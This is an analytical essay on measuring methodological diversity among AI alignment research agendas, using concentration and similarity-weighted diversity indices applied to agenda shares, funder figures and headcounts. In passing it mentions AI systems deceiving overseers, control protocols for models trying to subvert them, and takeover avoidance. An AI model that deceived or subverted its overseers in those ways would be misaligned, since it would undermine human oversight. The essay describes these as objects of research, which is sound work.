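# Measuring whether AI alignment research agendas differ in method or only in name

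## What makes two research agendas different

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them, and to keep very capable systems from doing large-scale harm. Researchers at AI companies, universities, nonprofits and government institutes usually describe this work in terms of research agendas, and dozens exist. Nobody knows which approach will work, so it seems sensible to try many, but this helps only if the agendas differ in ways that matter. Several agendas that depend on the same false assumption could all fail at once.

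Most current alignment research concerns language models. A language model is a neural network, which is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. Chatbots are language models with further training.

Much of that further training uses human feedback. People rate a model's answers, pick the better of two, or write good answers, and the developer then adjusts the weights so the model produces more of what people preferred. Researchers also use people's judgements to test a model after training.

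Interpretability researchers record the numbers that pass through a neural network while it runs and try to find which patterns correspond to a concept or to a step in a calculation. One hope is to detect a dangerous tendency that never shows up in the model's answers. Evaluation researchers give a model tasks or traps and record how it behaves, for instance whether it deceives a user. Formal agent theorists study idealised decision-makers mathematically, on questions such as whether an agent that can rewrite itself would keep its original goals. Much of this work needs no trained model.

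### The agenda as a unit of counting

The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Methodology* gives three possible grounds for treating a body of work as one agenda: "Similar methods, similar aims, or something sociological about leaders and collaborators." Two groups with the same methods and aims can therefore appear as two agendas because they have different leaders, so the number of agendas is not a measure of the number of methods. Agendas also vary in size and organisation. They range from the tightly organised Circuits work at the AI company Anthropic to "iterative alignment", a very large body of work with no leader that tries to improve models' behaviour gradually by optimising their output.

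The review is an annual survey by the research firm Arb Research. It is meant to orient newcomers, let people look up current work and whom to ask about it, and record what didn't work. Its compilers call it shallow because they are not specialists in most of what they cover and spent about two hours on each entry. The third edition covers about 70 agendas over the year to 30 November 2025.

To compile it, the team gathered more than 3,000 links: preprints with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, all papers by about 120 safety researchers, posts from two web forums used by the field, and several curated lists. A language model filtered the links for relevance and made a first assignment to agendas. That pass had systematic omissions, so people reclassified the filtered links by hand, and between 700 and 800 were included. The team then asked ten friends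 in the field to review the draft, and 50 technical researchers to check the parts they knew. Some errors apparently remained, since three items in one entry had working links under titles that match no real paper. The scope leaves out policy and misuse, among other things, and the compilers concede that they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems".

The categories come from human judgement. The team started from the previous year's list, then split and merged agendas. They also tried having an AI system rebuild the taxonomy from the papers upwards, and tried automated clustering, but neither gave good results. In 2024 the top-level division was between "control" and "understanding"; in 2025 it was between "black-box" methods, which treat the model as a sealed unit, and "white-box" methods, which examine its internals. A change in the number of agendas from one year to the next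 may therefore be an editing decision. Others divide the field differently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a chapter on risk assessment and another on developing trustworthy systems, which it subdivides into specification, design and verification. Counting its categories would give a different number for largely the same research.

### Five levels of difference

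Research agendas can differ in their labels, target problems, methods, sources of evidence and background assumptions, and a difference in one implies little about the others.

An agenda's label is what people call the work. Its target problem is the difficulty it would remove if it succeeded. For example, Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) lists 24 agendas under the difficulty of specifying human values. Its method is what the researchers do, such as training models, taking measurements inside them or proving theorems.

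The evidence an agenda relies on is easy to overlook because differences in method can obscure it. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person decides who won. This looks nothing like asking people to rate chatbot answers, but in both cases researchers rely on human judgment to tell whether things went well. Both therefore have trouble with any kind of question that people systematically get wrong.

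An agenda's background assumptions are what must be true of the world, and of future AI in particular, for its results to be useful. One small agenda, "high-actuation spaces", starts from the objection that interpretability assumes a stable underlying kind of computation, so today's techniques for reading and steering a network would not carry over if later AI systems ran on something else. Interpretability and training on human feedback use different methods and evidence, but in their usual form both assume that the systems to worry about will resemble today's language models.

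Nominal diversity is the number and evenness of agendas as people label them. Methodological diversity is how much agendas differ in their methods, their evidence and the assumptions they depend on. A field can have high nominal diversity but little methodological diversity.

### How names mislead

Psychologists ran into this problem a century ago. In *Interpretation of Educational Measurements*, Kelley (1927) estimated that school tests of "intelligence" and "achievement" overlapped by at least 90 per cent in what they measured. Teachers nonetheless spoke of bright underachievers and dull overachievers as if the tests separated them. Kelley called this the jangle fallacy, the mistake of assuming that two things differ because their names do. He argued that any judgement of difference between the tests has to rest on the part they don't share. Jangle is therefore a matter of degree, which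 one can try to measure.

The 2025 Shallow Review appears to list the same method under different names. Its entry on inference-time steering covers manipulating a model's internal representations without changing its weights, and its entry on activation engineering covers modifying a model's internal activations to steer its output. The review classifies the first as black-box and the second as white-box. *Pragmatic interpretability* (Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025) describes a third agenda that has steering among its main tools. The agendas may differ in who does the work and what they hope to get from it, and inference-time steering also includes methods that adjust the probabilities of a model's next words. Still, the three entries should not be counted as three separate methods.

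Informed people disagree about how much an old idea must change before it counts as a new agenda. Some years ago, when by one estimate about 150 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, a critic in an online discussion complained that research groups were multiplying but agendas were not, and that nearly every agenda on a recent list was at least five years old. The critic's example was "eliciting latent knowledge", the attempt to get a model to report what it internally represents as true. The critic considered it a later form of scalable oversight, the older search for ways to supervise systems that outperform their supervisors. Another participant thought that both groups and agendas were multiplying rapidly. Taken literally, the complaint is now out of date, because the 2025 review has new sections on character training and model specifications, among others. The addition of these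 sections doesn't establish whether the methods in them are new.

The opposite mistake is older. Kelley credits it to a Professor Aikins, by way of the psychologist Edward Thorndike, whose example was the phrase "college student". It covers part-time and full-time students, undergraduates and graduates, and because the phrase always sounds the same, people treat it as one concept. This is the jingle fallacy, and "alignment" is a fine specimen. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, separate three things that researchers mean by the word:

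- Task Reliability: a model's measurable behaviour matches what its developers intended.
- Social Judiciousness: an AI system, in the setting where people actually use it, does not create or worsen undesirable social trends.
- Takeover Avoidance: a future, highly capable system does not optimise for outcomes such as seizing control from humans.

The three differ in what is to be aligned and what it should be aligned with. One auditor may check a system for demographic bias while another checks whether it can copy itself onto other computers. Both may say that they do alignment audits, yet they may share almost no techniques.

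Jha and colleagues go further and argue that the three aims compete. For example, someone worried about misinformation will welcome work that makes a model less likely to state falsehoods with confidence, but someone worried about takeover may object that it makes the model more competent, including at deceiving its overseers. This stronger claim is less secure. Jha and colleagues leave it to future experiments to test whether such work measurably raises the capacity for deception, and they grant that some projects, such as filtering training data, serve more than one aim. Counting agendas requires only the weaker claim that one word covers several projects.

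Jha and colleagues also answer a critic who wants quantitative evidence, such as citation counts or surveys, before accepting any of this. They reply that one has to know what the disagreements are before judging whether a given method of counting captures them. That seems right, though counting can also reveal divisions that nobody had thought to look for.

### Asking the researchers, and counting them

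A more direct approach is to ask alignment researchers whether the field covers enough ground. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports a survey conducted in spring 2024 for AE Studio, a company with its own alignment research. About 125 alignment researchers rated their agreement with statements on a five-point scale. In general, they did not think that current agendas covered the plausible approaches well or that the field was on track to solve alignment. They were most excited about evaluation and interpretability, and least excited about theory.

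The survey recorded opinion at one moment, from volunteers who mostly came through a single post on the forum LessWrong. "Coverage" is also ambiguous between the levels set out above. Respondents would have ticked the same box whether they thought everyone was neglecting some problem or thought everyone was attacking the right problems with the same tools.

The survey also found that most respondents were under 30 and at least 84 per cent were men. This is evidence of sameness among the researchers, which is distinct from sameness in their research. Messeri and Crockett (2024) make this distinction in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*. They fear that scientists' growing reliance on AI tools will produce both a monoculture of knowers, in which the standpoints from which people do science are too uniform, and a monoculture of knowing, in which the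 questions and methods are. As an example of the second, they say that once online studies became popular in social science, self-report questionnaires crowded out measurements of behaviour because questionnaires are easy to put online. A monoculture of knowing also brings an "illusion of exploratory breadth", in which researchers mistake the hypotheses their favoured tools can test for all the hypotheses there are.

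Messeri and Crockett cite evidence that teams with varied training and problem-solving styles do better on hard problems, so the make-up of a field may well influence its methods. But it is a poor substitute for examining the methods themselves, because researchers of every age and background could all be collecting ratings of the same chatbot. In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) also distinguish who does science from how it is done, and they restrict their simulations to the latter, which is where methodological diversity belongs too.

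### Variety, balance and disparity

The word "diverse" combines several ideas. Stirling (2007), in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, compared how fields from ecology to energy policy use the word and found three properties behind all the uses. Variety is the number of categories. Balance is how evenly the elements are spread across those categories. Disparity is how different the categories are from one another. Increasing any one of these while holding the others fixed increases diversity, but none is sufficient alone.

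His examples show why. A community of twenty beetle species is less diverse than one with somewhat fewer species drawn from insects, reptiles and mammals. An electricity system split equally among four fuels (lignite, brown coal, oil and gas) is less diverse than one that runs on coal, nuclear and renewables. Disparity alone can also mislead, since a system that gets 90 per cent of its power from one of three very different sources is arguably less diverse than one split evenly among three more similar sources.

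Disparity also comes first in a sense, because someone has to decide what counts as different before there are any categories to count. Stirling warns that measures of variety and balance can be highly sensitive to arbitrary conventions of language about where one category ends and the next begins. Counting two agendas that differ only in name as separate categories would therefore carry the jangle fallacy into these measures.

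He also warns advocates of diversity that it is a property of a whole system, though people often invoke it to support a single option they favour for other reasons. Berg and colleagues concluded from their survey that neglected approaches deserve more pursuit, and they say openly that their company is keen on such approaches. They may be right, but an unpopular agenda adds diversity only to the extent that it differs from what the field already has. Diversification also has a drawback, since it usually means backing options that one rates below the favourite.

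Applying each measure to the same portfolio shows how much the choice of measure matters. A portfolio is the set of agendas in a field, together with the share of money, people or papers that each receives. The portfolio below is invented, although its agendas resemble real ones.

| Agenda | Share | What the researchers do | What they take as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Training on human feedback | 30% | Train a language model towards answers that people prefer | People's ratings and comparisons |
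| B. Training on AI feedback under written principles | 20% | Train a language model towards answers that another model prefers, given a list of principles | The second model's ratings |
| C. Debate judged by people | 15% | Have AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge | The judge's verdicts |
| D. Interpretability of language models | 20% | Look for meaningful patterns inside the network | Measurements of the network's internals |
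| E. Behavioural evaluation of language models | 10% | Set models tasks and traps | Records of what the models do |
| F. Formal theory of agents | 5% | Prove theorems about idealised decision-makers | Proofs |

Counting by label gives a variety of six. The balance is middling, with A receiving six times as much as F. People will argue about disparity. A and B both train a language model towards answers that a judge scores highly, and differ mainly in who the judge is. Someone who considers that difference a detail will count five agendas, the largest with half of the portfolio. Someone who also puts debate in that group, because it too depends on a judge's verdict, will count four, the largest with 65 per cent.

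## Concentration of funding and headcount

Counting the agendas in the invented portfolio ignores how much funding and headcount each one has. Concentration measures account for each agenda's share. They take the list of categories as given, so they measure variety and balance but not disparity.

The formulas come from different disciplines, and their raw values are hard to compare. Converting each value into an effective number makes them comparable. The effective number is the number of equally large, wholly distinct categories that would give the same value.

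### From shares to effective numbers

The shares, p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, add up to 1. For agendas A to F, they are 0.30, 0.20, 0.15, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05.

The top-k share is the sum of the k largest shares. Here, the three largest agendas (A, B and D) have a combined share of 0.70. With N equal categories, any three would hold 3/N, so a top-3 share of 0.70 corresponds to 3/0.70 = 4.3 equal categories. The measure is easy to explain, but it does not reflect how the top three agendas divide their share or how the remaining agendas divide theirs.

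The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, is the sum of the squared shares:

HHI = p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²

The portfolio's HHI, the sum of its squared funding shares, is 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.0225 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.0025 = 0.205. This is the probability that two dollars drawn at random from the portfolio, with replacement, went to the same agenda. With N equal categories the index is N × (1/N)² = 1/N, so the effective number of agendas is 1/HHI, here 4.9. Squaring gives large categories more weight, so agenda A supplies 44 per cent of the index and F about 1 per cent.

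Shannon entropy comes from the mathematics of communication:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ)

Shannon entropy, H, measures how surprised one would be, on average, to learn which agenda a randomly chosen dollar went to. If agenda A received all the funding, H would be 0. If N agendas received equal funding, H would be ln N, so the effective number of agendas is e raised to the power H. The portfolio has H = 1.67, which gives an effective number of 5.3.

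The ecologist Mark Hill showed in 1973 that these measures belong to one family, now called Hill numbers:

D(q) = (p₁^q + p₂^q + … + pₙ^q)^(1/(1−q))

A higher order q gives large categories more weight. At q = 0 every category counts equally, so the result is the number of categories, 6. The formula is undefined at q = 1, but as q approaches 1 the result approaches the entropy figure of 5.3. At q = 2 it is 1/HHI, or 4.9. As q grows without limit, only the largest share matters and the result falls to 1/0.30 = 3.3. All four values are correct for the same portfolio, but low orders are more useful for someone worried about losing rare approaches, and high orders for someone worried about dominance.

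### Concentration among funders

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) has recent figures on who pays for AI safety work. Manifund is a platform for public grantmaking and a small funder itself. The edition of 1 November 2026 gives these amounts, many of them best guesses:

| Funder | 2025, $ million | Expected 2026, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
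| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | 10 |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 |
| Transformative AI Fund (formerly Long-Term Future Fund) | 1.2 | 4 |

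The 2025 column has an HHI of 0.54 and an effective number of 1.8 funders. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for 72 per cent of the total and nearly all of the HHI. Most of its money comes from two people, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The expected figures for 2026 give an HHI of 0.33 and an effective number of 3.0. The effective number based on entropy is higher in both years and also rises, from 2.8 to 4.9.

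It is less clear how much of this change is real. Astralis and GTR have no 2025 figure, though Astralis had already given out money by then. If, for illustration, it gave $20 million that year, the 2025 effective number rises from 1.8 to 2.0. The 2026 figures are mostly plans. Manifund estimates $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in AI resilience grants, but had not published a list of them by November. If that estimate is replaced with $130 million, the 2026 effective number is 2.8. Longview's $200 million comes from a web page it has since taken down. Coefficient's $1 billion is its allocation to catastrophic risks generally, and Macroscopic's $100 million is a ceiling for all its focus areas, including animal welfare.

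The summer edition's figures for 2026 gave an HHI of about 0.37 and an effective number of funders of 2.7. Between the two editions, the compiler added Astralis, cut the estimate for Longview from $350 million to $200 million, and raised the estimates for two funds whose grant rounds were larger than planned. Some of the apparent fall in concentration between summer and November therefore comes from the compiler's revisions, not from changes in funding. The summer *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) noted that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had all been in the field for a long time.

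Some dollars appear in two rows. Coefficient gave BlueDot a three-year grant of $25.6 million in 2025, and BlueDot makes grants of its own. The Tactical Opportunities Fund gives some of its money through Manifund. Manifund expects such overlaps to make little difference overall, and this seems right, because deleting BlueDot and Manifund from the 2026 column leaves the effective number at 3.0.

It is harder to decide what counts as one funder. The Survival and Flourishing Fund used to distribute the money of one donor, Jaan Tallinn, but Moskovitz supplied $29 million of the $63 million in its main 2026 round. Counting by whose money it is would move that $29 million to Coefficient's row and lower the effective number to 2.9. It would also split Longview's single row, which consists mostly of grants it recommends to several donors. Counting by who picks the grants seems better for judging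 research diversity, but some rows then combine the choices of many people. The Survival and Flourishing Fund used twelve recommenders in 2026, and about 40 other people each hold a budget of $400,000 to $500,000 for faster grants. These rows are small beside Coefficient's, so splitting them would not change the measured concentration much.

Spending inside companies could change the effective number a great deal. The table covers grantmakers and leaves out most government programmes and what AI companies pay their own alignment researchers. If, for illustration, three companies each spent $300 million a year on such work, adding them to the 2026 column would raise the effective number from 3.0 to 5.4, a bigger change than all the corrections above. The table also mixes research with policy work and training programmes, so it is a better guide to who can sustain the field than to who pays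 for alignment research in particular.

These values would be high in competition law. Under their 2023 merger guidelines, the US Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission multiply the HHI by 10,000 and classify a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. They presume that a merger is harmful if it leaves a market above 1,800 and raises the index by more than 100 points. On this scale, the HHI was about 5,400 for AI safety funders in 2025 and 2,050 for the invented portfolio of agendas, so both are above the threshold for high concentration.

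The HHI threshold of 0.18 for high concentration does not carry over to research agendas, and nobody has shown that research suffers at that level in particular. Regulators use the threshold to screen mergers between sellers that might raise prices, and they first define the market by asking which products customers would switch between. Research agendas have no prices. A funder is closer to a buyer, and a dominant buyer exercises its power (monopsony) through what it declines to pay for. The threshold would also classify any field with five or fewer agendas as highly concentrated, however evenly funding or headcount is divided, because even five equal agendas have an HHI of 0.20.

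### One funder, many methods

We cannot reliably infer how concentrated funding is across agendas from how concentrated it is across funders. If a single foundation paid for the whole invented portfolio, the HHI would be 1 across funders but still 0.205 across agendas. If five foundations instead gave equal amounts, all to agenda A, the HHI would be 0.20 across funders and 1 across agendas.

Coefficient resembles the first case, at least by its own account. Berger and Oehlsen write in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that it has from early on funded grantees who disagreed about both the risks and the remedies, and that it regarded this as a feature of its approach. They mention two papers from groups it had funded, one finding that language models could help untrained people develop new pathogens and the other finding that current models added little to the risk of a biological attack.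 The technical work they value includes scalable oversight, interpretability, and information security.

One organisation still decides how much funding each method gets. The guide to its $40 million call for technical proposals in 2025 described 21 research areas. Open Philanthropy (2025) starred its favourites, marked others as having to clear a high bar, and advised applicants to choose a starred topic if they could. If applicants follow this advice, the field's distribution of work will reflect the preferences of a few grantmakers.

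Spending can also be very uneven across a long list of areas. In 2024 someone outside the organisation sorted the technical AI safety grants in its database by topic. Of the $28 million granted that year, 68 per cent went to evaluations and benchmarks, mostly through one call for proposals on benchmarks for language models. The square of that share is 0.46, so the effective number of topics is between 1.8, if the rest of the money went to a single topic, and 2.2, if every remaining dollar went to a different one. Technical grants outside evaluation had fallen from $62 million in 2022 to $43 million in 2023 and a projected $11 million in 2024.

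The person who made this breakdown classified most grants by name alone and expected errors. The breakdown is also out of date. Manifund counts 189 grants worth $324 million from Coefficient's main AI fund in 2025, and 75 worth $241 million in the first ten months of 2026. Those totals aren't divided by research area, so they don't show whether funding still leans towards evaluation. They are also incomplete, because a $160 million grant announced in July 2026 is missing from the public database.

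Conversely, many funders sometimes back the same work. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the principal supporters of a single research organisation. Since an organisation may pursue several methods, a closer example is sparse coding, an interpretability technique that breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features, ideally one per concept. The 2025 Shallow Review's list of its funders begins "everyone, roughly".

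### Whether a second large funder would help

In 2026 an adviser to wealthy donors wrote that he would prefer a 2027 with two Coefficients of the present size to one in which Coefficient is twice as big. Based on the expected 2026 figures, doubling Coefficient would lower the effective number of funders to 2.0, while adding a second one would raise it to 3.8 for the same total spending.

His main reason is that grantees depend on one funder. A single programme officer's decision, made under uncertainty, can determine whether a grantee survives, and he has sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient would think of a plan. Even a very good officer has blind spots, and a separate organisation is more likely to catch them than a colleague is. A scandal or lost fortune at a dominant funder also affects the whole field, as the collapse of the FTX Foundation showed on a smaller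 scale. He also doubts that one team can assess $100,000 and $100 million grants equally well, or that any large grantmaker can more than double its giving each year. The limit on growth matters because he expects a windfall of more than $37 billion from people who have grown rich on AI.

He proposes a different test of over-concentration, which is whether anyone else could become a grantee's majority funder if the present one left. The HHI for the whole field can't be used for this test because it would be the same whether Agenda F had four funders or one. The test would need a separate funder HHI for each agenda, calculated from grants classified by both funder and agenda. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, which has the most detailed list of agendas, does not collate public funding figures.

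The adviser acknowledges that new foundations would compete for the few experienced grantmakers, make worse grants at first and lose economies of scale, and that two funders may accidentally pay for the same thing. He accepts these short-term drawbacks in exchange for a sturdier system. To the objection that new foundations might hire from the same circle and end up with the same opinions, he replies that there are plenty of capable people outside it. The hiring objection matters most for research diversity, because adding a second funder who thinks like the first would leave the agendas unchanged.

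He calls the unilateralist's curse the most concerning objection. When several funders can each act alone, a harmful project needs the support of only the most optimistic one. If each funder has a 10 per cent chance of mistaking a particular harmful project for a good one, the chance that at least one of five funders judging independently backs it is 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41. He answers that there would realistically be fewer than fifteen large funders, who can consult one another, and that a lone funder has no peer to talk it out of a mistake. Having several funders also helps good ideas that are easy to overlook. If each funder has an even chance of rejecting such an idea, five independent funders all reject it only 3 per cent of the time.

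He advises donors and runs his own global health fund, and he asks readers to discount his argument accordingly. On balance, his case that having a handful of large funders would protect grantees seems persuasive. It would lead to different research only if the new funders judged proposals differently, which their number does not guarantee.

### Counting people

Funding figures understate the size of agendas whose research is cheap. A theorist needs little more than a salary, whereas a team that trains models also needs expensive computing. Headcount may therefore be the fairer basis for comparing agendas, but the headcount data are worse than the funding data.

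The 2025 Shallow Review estimates full-time equivalents for many of its agendas, counting two people working half-time as one. Most estimates are wide ranges. It gives 100 to 200 for reverse engineering of networks, 20 to 100 for activation engineering, 10 to 100 for chain-of-thought monitoring (checking a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour), and 5 to 50 for control (designing protocols for getting useful work out of a model that may be trying to subvert them). For these four alone, the effective number of agendas is 1.4 if reverse engineering is at the top of its range and the others are at the bottom, and 3.8 if the reverse is true. The effective number for four agendas must lie between 1 and 4, so the estimates are consistent with almost any possible value.

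Headcount estimates can also be unreliable for small agendas. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* put one agent-theory group at 1 to 10 people, but the group's leader replied that the average for the year was 2. The midpoint of the range, 5.5, is nearly three times the leader's figure.

The same people are also listed under several agendas, as the Shallow Review acknowledges. Its entries for "pragmatic interpretability" and "other interpretability" begin with the same names and give the same estimate of 30 to 60, so adding them could count one group twice. Shares must add up to 1, so a person who divides their time evenly among three agendas should count as a third in each, but only the researchers could supply those fractions.

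A count from September 2025 avoids some of this by assigning each organisation to one subfield. It lists 70 technical organisations, and those still active have about 620 full-time equivalents. Adding up the active rows gives 122 in interpretability, 100 in evaluation, 82 in language-model safety and 210 in a category called "miscellaneous". The other thirteen categories are smaller. The HHI is 0.20, and the effective number of categories is 5.0.

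The effective number of 5.0 treats "miscellaneous" as a single agenda, which it isn't. If all 210 people in that category belonged under language-model safety, the effective number would be 3.5, and if each of them worked on a separate agenda, it would be almost 12. The count also puts all 40 of Anthropic's people under interpretability and lists one organisation twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in the other. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university research centre, objected that the centre had roughly 18 technical staff rather than 10, and that the list left out many academics and Chinese groups. The total is better described as a count of people at organisations known for AI safety.

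Company work is again the biggest gap. The September count has 90 people across Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta. The Shallow Review puts iterative alignment alone at more than 500 people "in some sense", mostly on AI company teams that do the later stages of training. Adding 500 people to the September count as a separate category lowers the effective number from 5.0 to 3.9. They belong in the count only if making a commercial chatbot behave well is alignment research, which people in the field disagree about.

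Paper counts are a poor substitute for the missing headcounts. The Shallow Review estimates that more than 100 people work on safeguards, the filters and monitors that companies run alongside their models, but lists only 6 papers. For sparse coding, it estimates 50 to 100 people and lists 44 papers. Counting papers would make sparse coding look about seven times as large as safeguards, though it may well employ fewer people. Outsiders can sometimes identify a company's safety teams but not find a public research agenda. Arb Research names several safety teams at OpenAI but lists "None" under "public alignment agenda".

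### New labels for the same work

Better data would not fix the main weakness of these measures. Suppose the people working on agenda A, training on human feedback, split into three equal groups and keep doing the same work. One group calls it preference learning, another reward modelling and the third post-training alignment. The portfolio now has eight labels, with shares of 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05.

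| Measure | Effective number before | Effective number after |
|---|---|---|
| Plain count (q = 0) | 6 | 8 |
| Shannon entropy (q = 1) | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| HHI (q = 2) | 4.9 | 6.9 |
| Top-3 share | 4.3 | 5.5 |
| Largest share (q without limit) | 3.3 | 5.0 |

Diversity appears higher on every measure, although no one has changed a method. The HHI falls from 0.205 to 0.145 because one share of 0.30, which added 0.09 when squared, has been replaced by three shares of 0.10, whose squares add only 0.03 in total.

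The measures differ in how much splitting an agenda can inflate them. Splitting A into m equal parts reduces its contribution to the HHI to 0.09/m, but the other agendas still contribute 0.115, so the effective number never passes 8.7. The entropy version of the effective number has no upper limit and grows in proportion to m^0.3. The plain count rises by one with each new label.

Merging labels makes the field look more concentrated. Treating A and B as one agenda gives an HHI of 0.325 and an effective number of 3.1, and adding C to them gives 0.475 and 2.1. The effective number for the same researchers doing the same work can therefore range from 2.1 to 6.9, depending on who names the agendas.

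No choice of q can fix this, because the formulas contain only shares. Indices that also count the similarity between agendas can discount the three new labels, but someone has to work out that similarity first.

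## Diversity indices that count similarity between agendas

Splitting agenda A into three labels raised every effective number because the formulas treat any two agendas as completely different. An index can avoid this assumption if it also takes a similarity matrix, a table that scores each pair of agendas from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical).

Suppose a well-read observer fills in such a table for the invented portfolio. Every pair among A, B and C gets 0.8, because all three measure success by a judge's verdict on a model's output. D and E get 0.5, because both study trained language models without trying to change them. Pairing A, B or C with D or E gives 0.4 for the shared subject matter. F, the formal theory of agents, gets 0 with every other agenda.

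| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| B | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| E | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

### The Leinster-Cobbold effective number

In 2012, Tom Leinster and Christina Cobbold published the most direct extension of the Hill numbers, for use in ecology. The first step is to calculate each agenda's "ordinariness", a term *Multiscale Structure in Eco-Evolutionary Dynamics* (2015) uses for species. It is the average similarity between that agenda and the agenda funded by a dollar drawn at random from the portfolio. For A this is 1 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.10 + 0 × 0.05 = 0.70.

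| Agenda | Share | Ordinariness | Share × ordinariness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.2100 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.1360 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.1005 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.1020 |
| E | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.0460 |
| F | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.5970 |

If oᵢ is the ordinariness of agenda i, the effective number of order q is

D(q) = (p₁ × o₁^(q−1) + p₂ × o₂^(q−1) + … + pₙ × oₙ^(q−1))^(1/(1−q))

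At q = 2 this is 1 divided by the total in the last column, so 1/0.597 ≈ 1.7. The six agendas are about as diverse as 1.7 equally large agendas with nothing in common.

The figure of 4.9, which ignored similarity, is a special case of the same formula. As *Representational Rényi heterogeneity* (2019) explains, when the similarity matrix has 1 on the diagonal and 0 everywhere else, each agenda's ordinariness equals its share, and the formula reduces to the Hill number. The HHI of 0.205 is the probability that two random dollars fund the same agenda, whereas 0.597 is the average similarity between the agendas they fund.

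The effective number still depends on the order q, falling from 2.6 at q = 0 to 1.8 at q = 1 and towards 1.4 as q grows without limit. F accounts for 1.0 of the 2.6 because no other agenda resembles it, even though it has only 5 per cent of the money.

If A is split into three labels of 0.10 each, with a similarity of 1 to one another, each label still has an ordinariness of 0.70. Together they contribute 3 × 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.21, as A did, so the effective number stays at 1.7. It is also unchanged at every other order. This protection depends on someone noticing that the three labels mean the same thing, but a small error has little effect. If they rate the similarity between the labels at 0.9 instead, the effective number rises only from 1.68 to 1.69.

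### Rao-Stirling diversity

Rao-Stirling diversity starts from differences. Let dᵢⱼ be the distance between agendas i and j, which can simply be 1 minus their similarity. Then

Rao-Stirling diversity = the sum, over all i and j, of pᵢ × pⱼ × dᵢⱼ

This is the average distance between the agendas of two dollars drawn at random. For the portfolio it is 1 − 0.597 = 0.40, against 0.80 if all six agendas were wholly distinct. *Journal Maps, Interactive Overlays, and the Measurement of Interdisciplinarity* (2013) traces the formula to Rao's 1982 work in mathematical biology and to Stirling's 2007 proposal to use it as a general measure for science and technology. Stirling counts each pair once instead of twice, which halves the value to 0.20, so anyone comparing published figures has to check which convention each one uses.

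With distances defined this way, the order-2 effective number is 1/(1 − Rao-Stirling diversity), so the two measures contain the same information on different scales. The effective number is easier to interpret because going from ten equally sized, wholly distinct agendas to twenty doubles it, but raises Rao-Stirling diversity only from 0.90 to 0.95.

Stirling also gives a version with two adjustable exponents, in which each pair contributes dᵢⱼ^α × (pᵢ × pⱼ)^β. With both exponents at 0, the sum is the number of pairs, 15 for six agendas, which measures variety. Setting only α to 0 removes disparity and leaves variety and balance. Setting only β to 0 removes the shares and leaves the sum of the distances, here 9.7. With both at 1, the sum reflects variety, balance and disparity. He offers this version as a tool for comparing people's assumptions, and doubts that any single index could combine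 the three properties in a uniquely robust way.

*Diversity and Interdisciplinarity* (2018) objects that the two factors in Rao-Stirling diversity, shares and distances, cannot cover the three concepts of variety, balance and disparity. The shares mix variety with balance. A fall in the index could therefore mean that an agenda closed, that a large one grew, or that two became more alike. Reporting the number of agendas and the HHI beside the index would help to tell these apart.

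### Weitzman diversity and the long tail

The economist Martin Weitzman left the shares out altogether. Weitzman (1992), in *On Diversity*, builds the value of a collection from the distances between its members, one member at a time:

V(S) = the largest value, over every member x of S, of V(S without x) + the distance from x to its nearest remaining member

A single agenda has a value of 0. Starting with A, adding B and then C adds 0.2 each. D adds 0.6, its distance from the nearest of the first three. E adds 0.5, its distance from D, and F adds 1. The total, 2.5, is a sum of distances, so it isn't an effective number.

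Any other order also gives 2.5 because these distances fit a family tree. Such distances are called ultrametric, which means that among any three agendas, the two largest distances are equal. For distances that don't fit a tree, different orders can give different totals, and Weitzman's formula takes the largest. *Towards Tractability of the Diversity of Query Answers* (2024) proves that computing this largest total is NP-hard in general, so no known method stays fast as the number of agendas grows.

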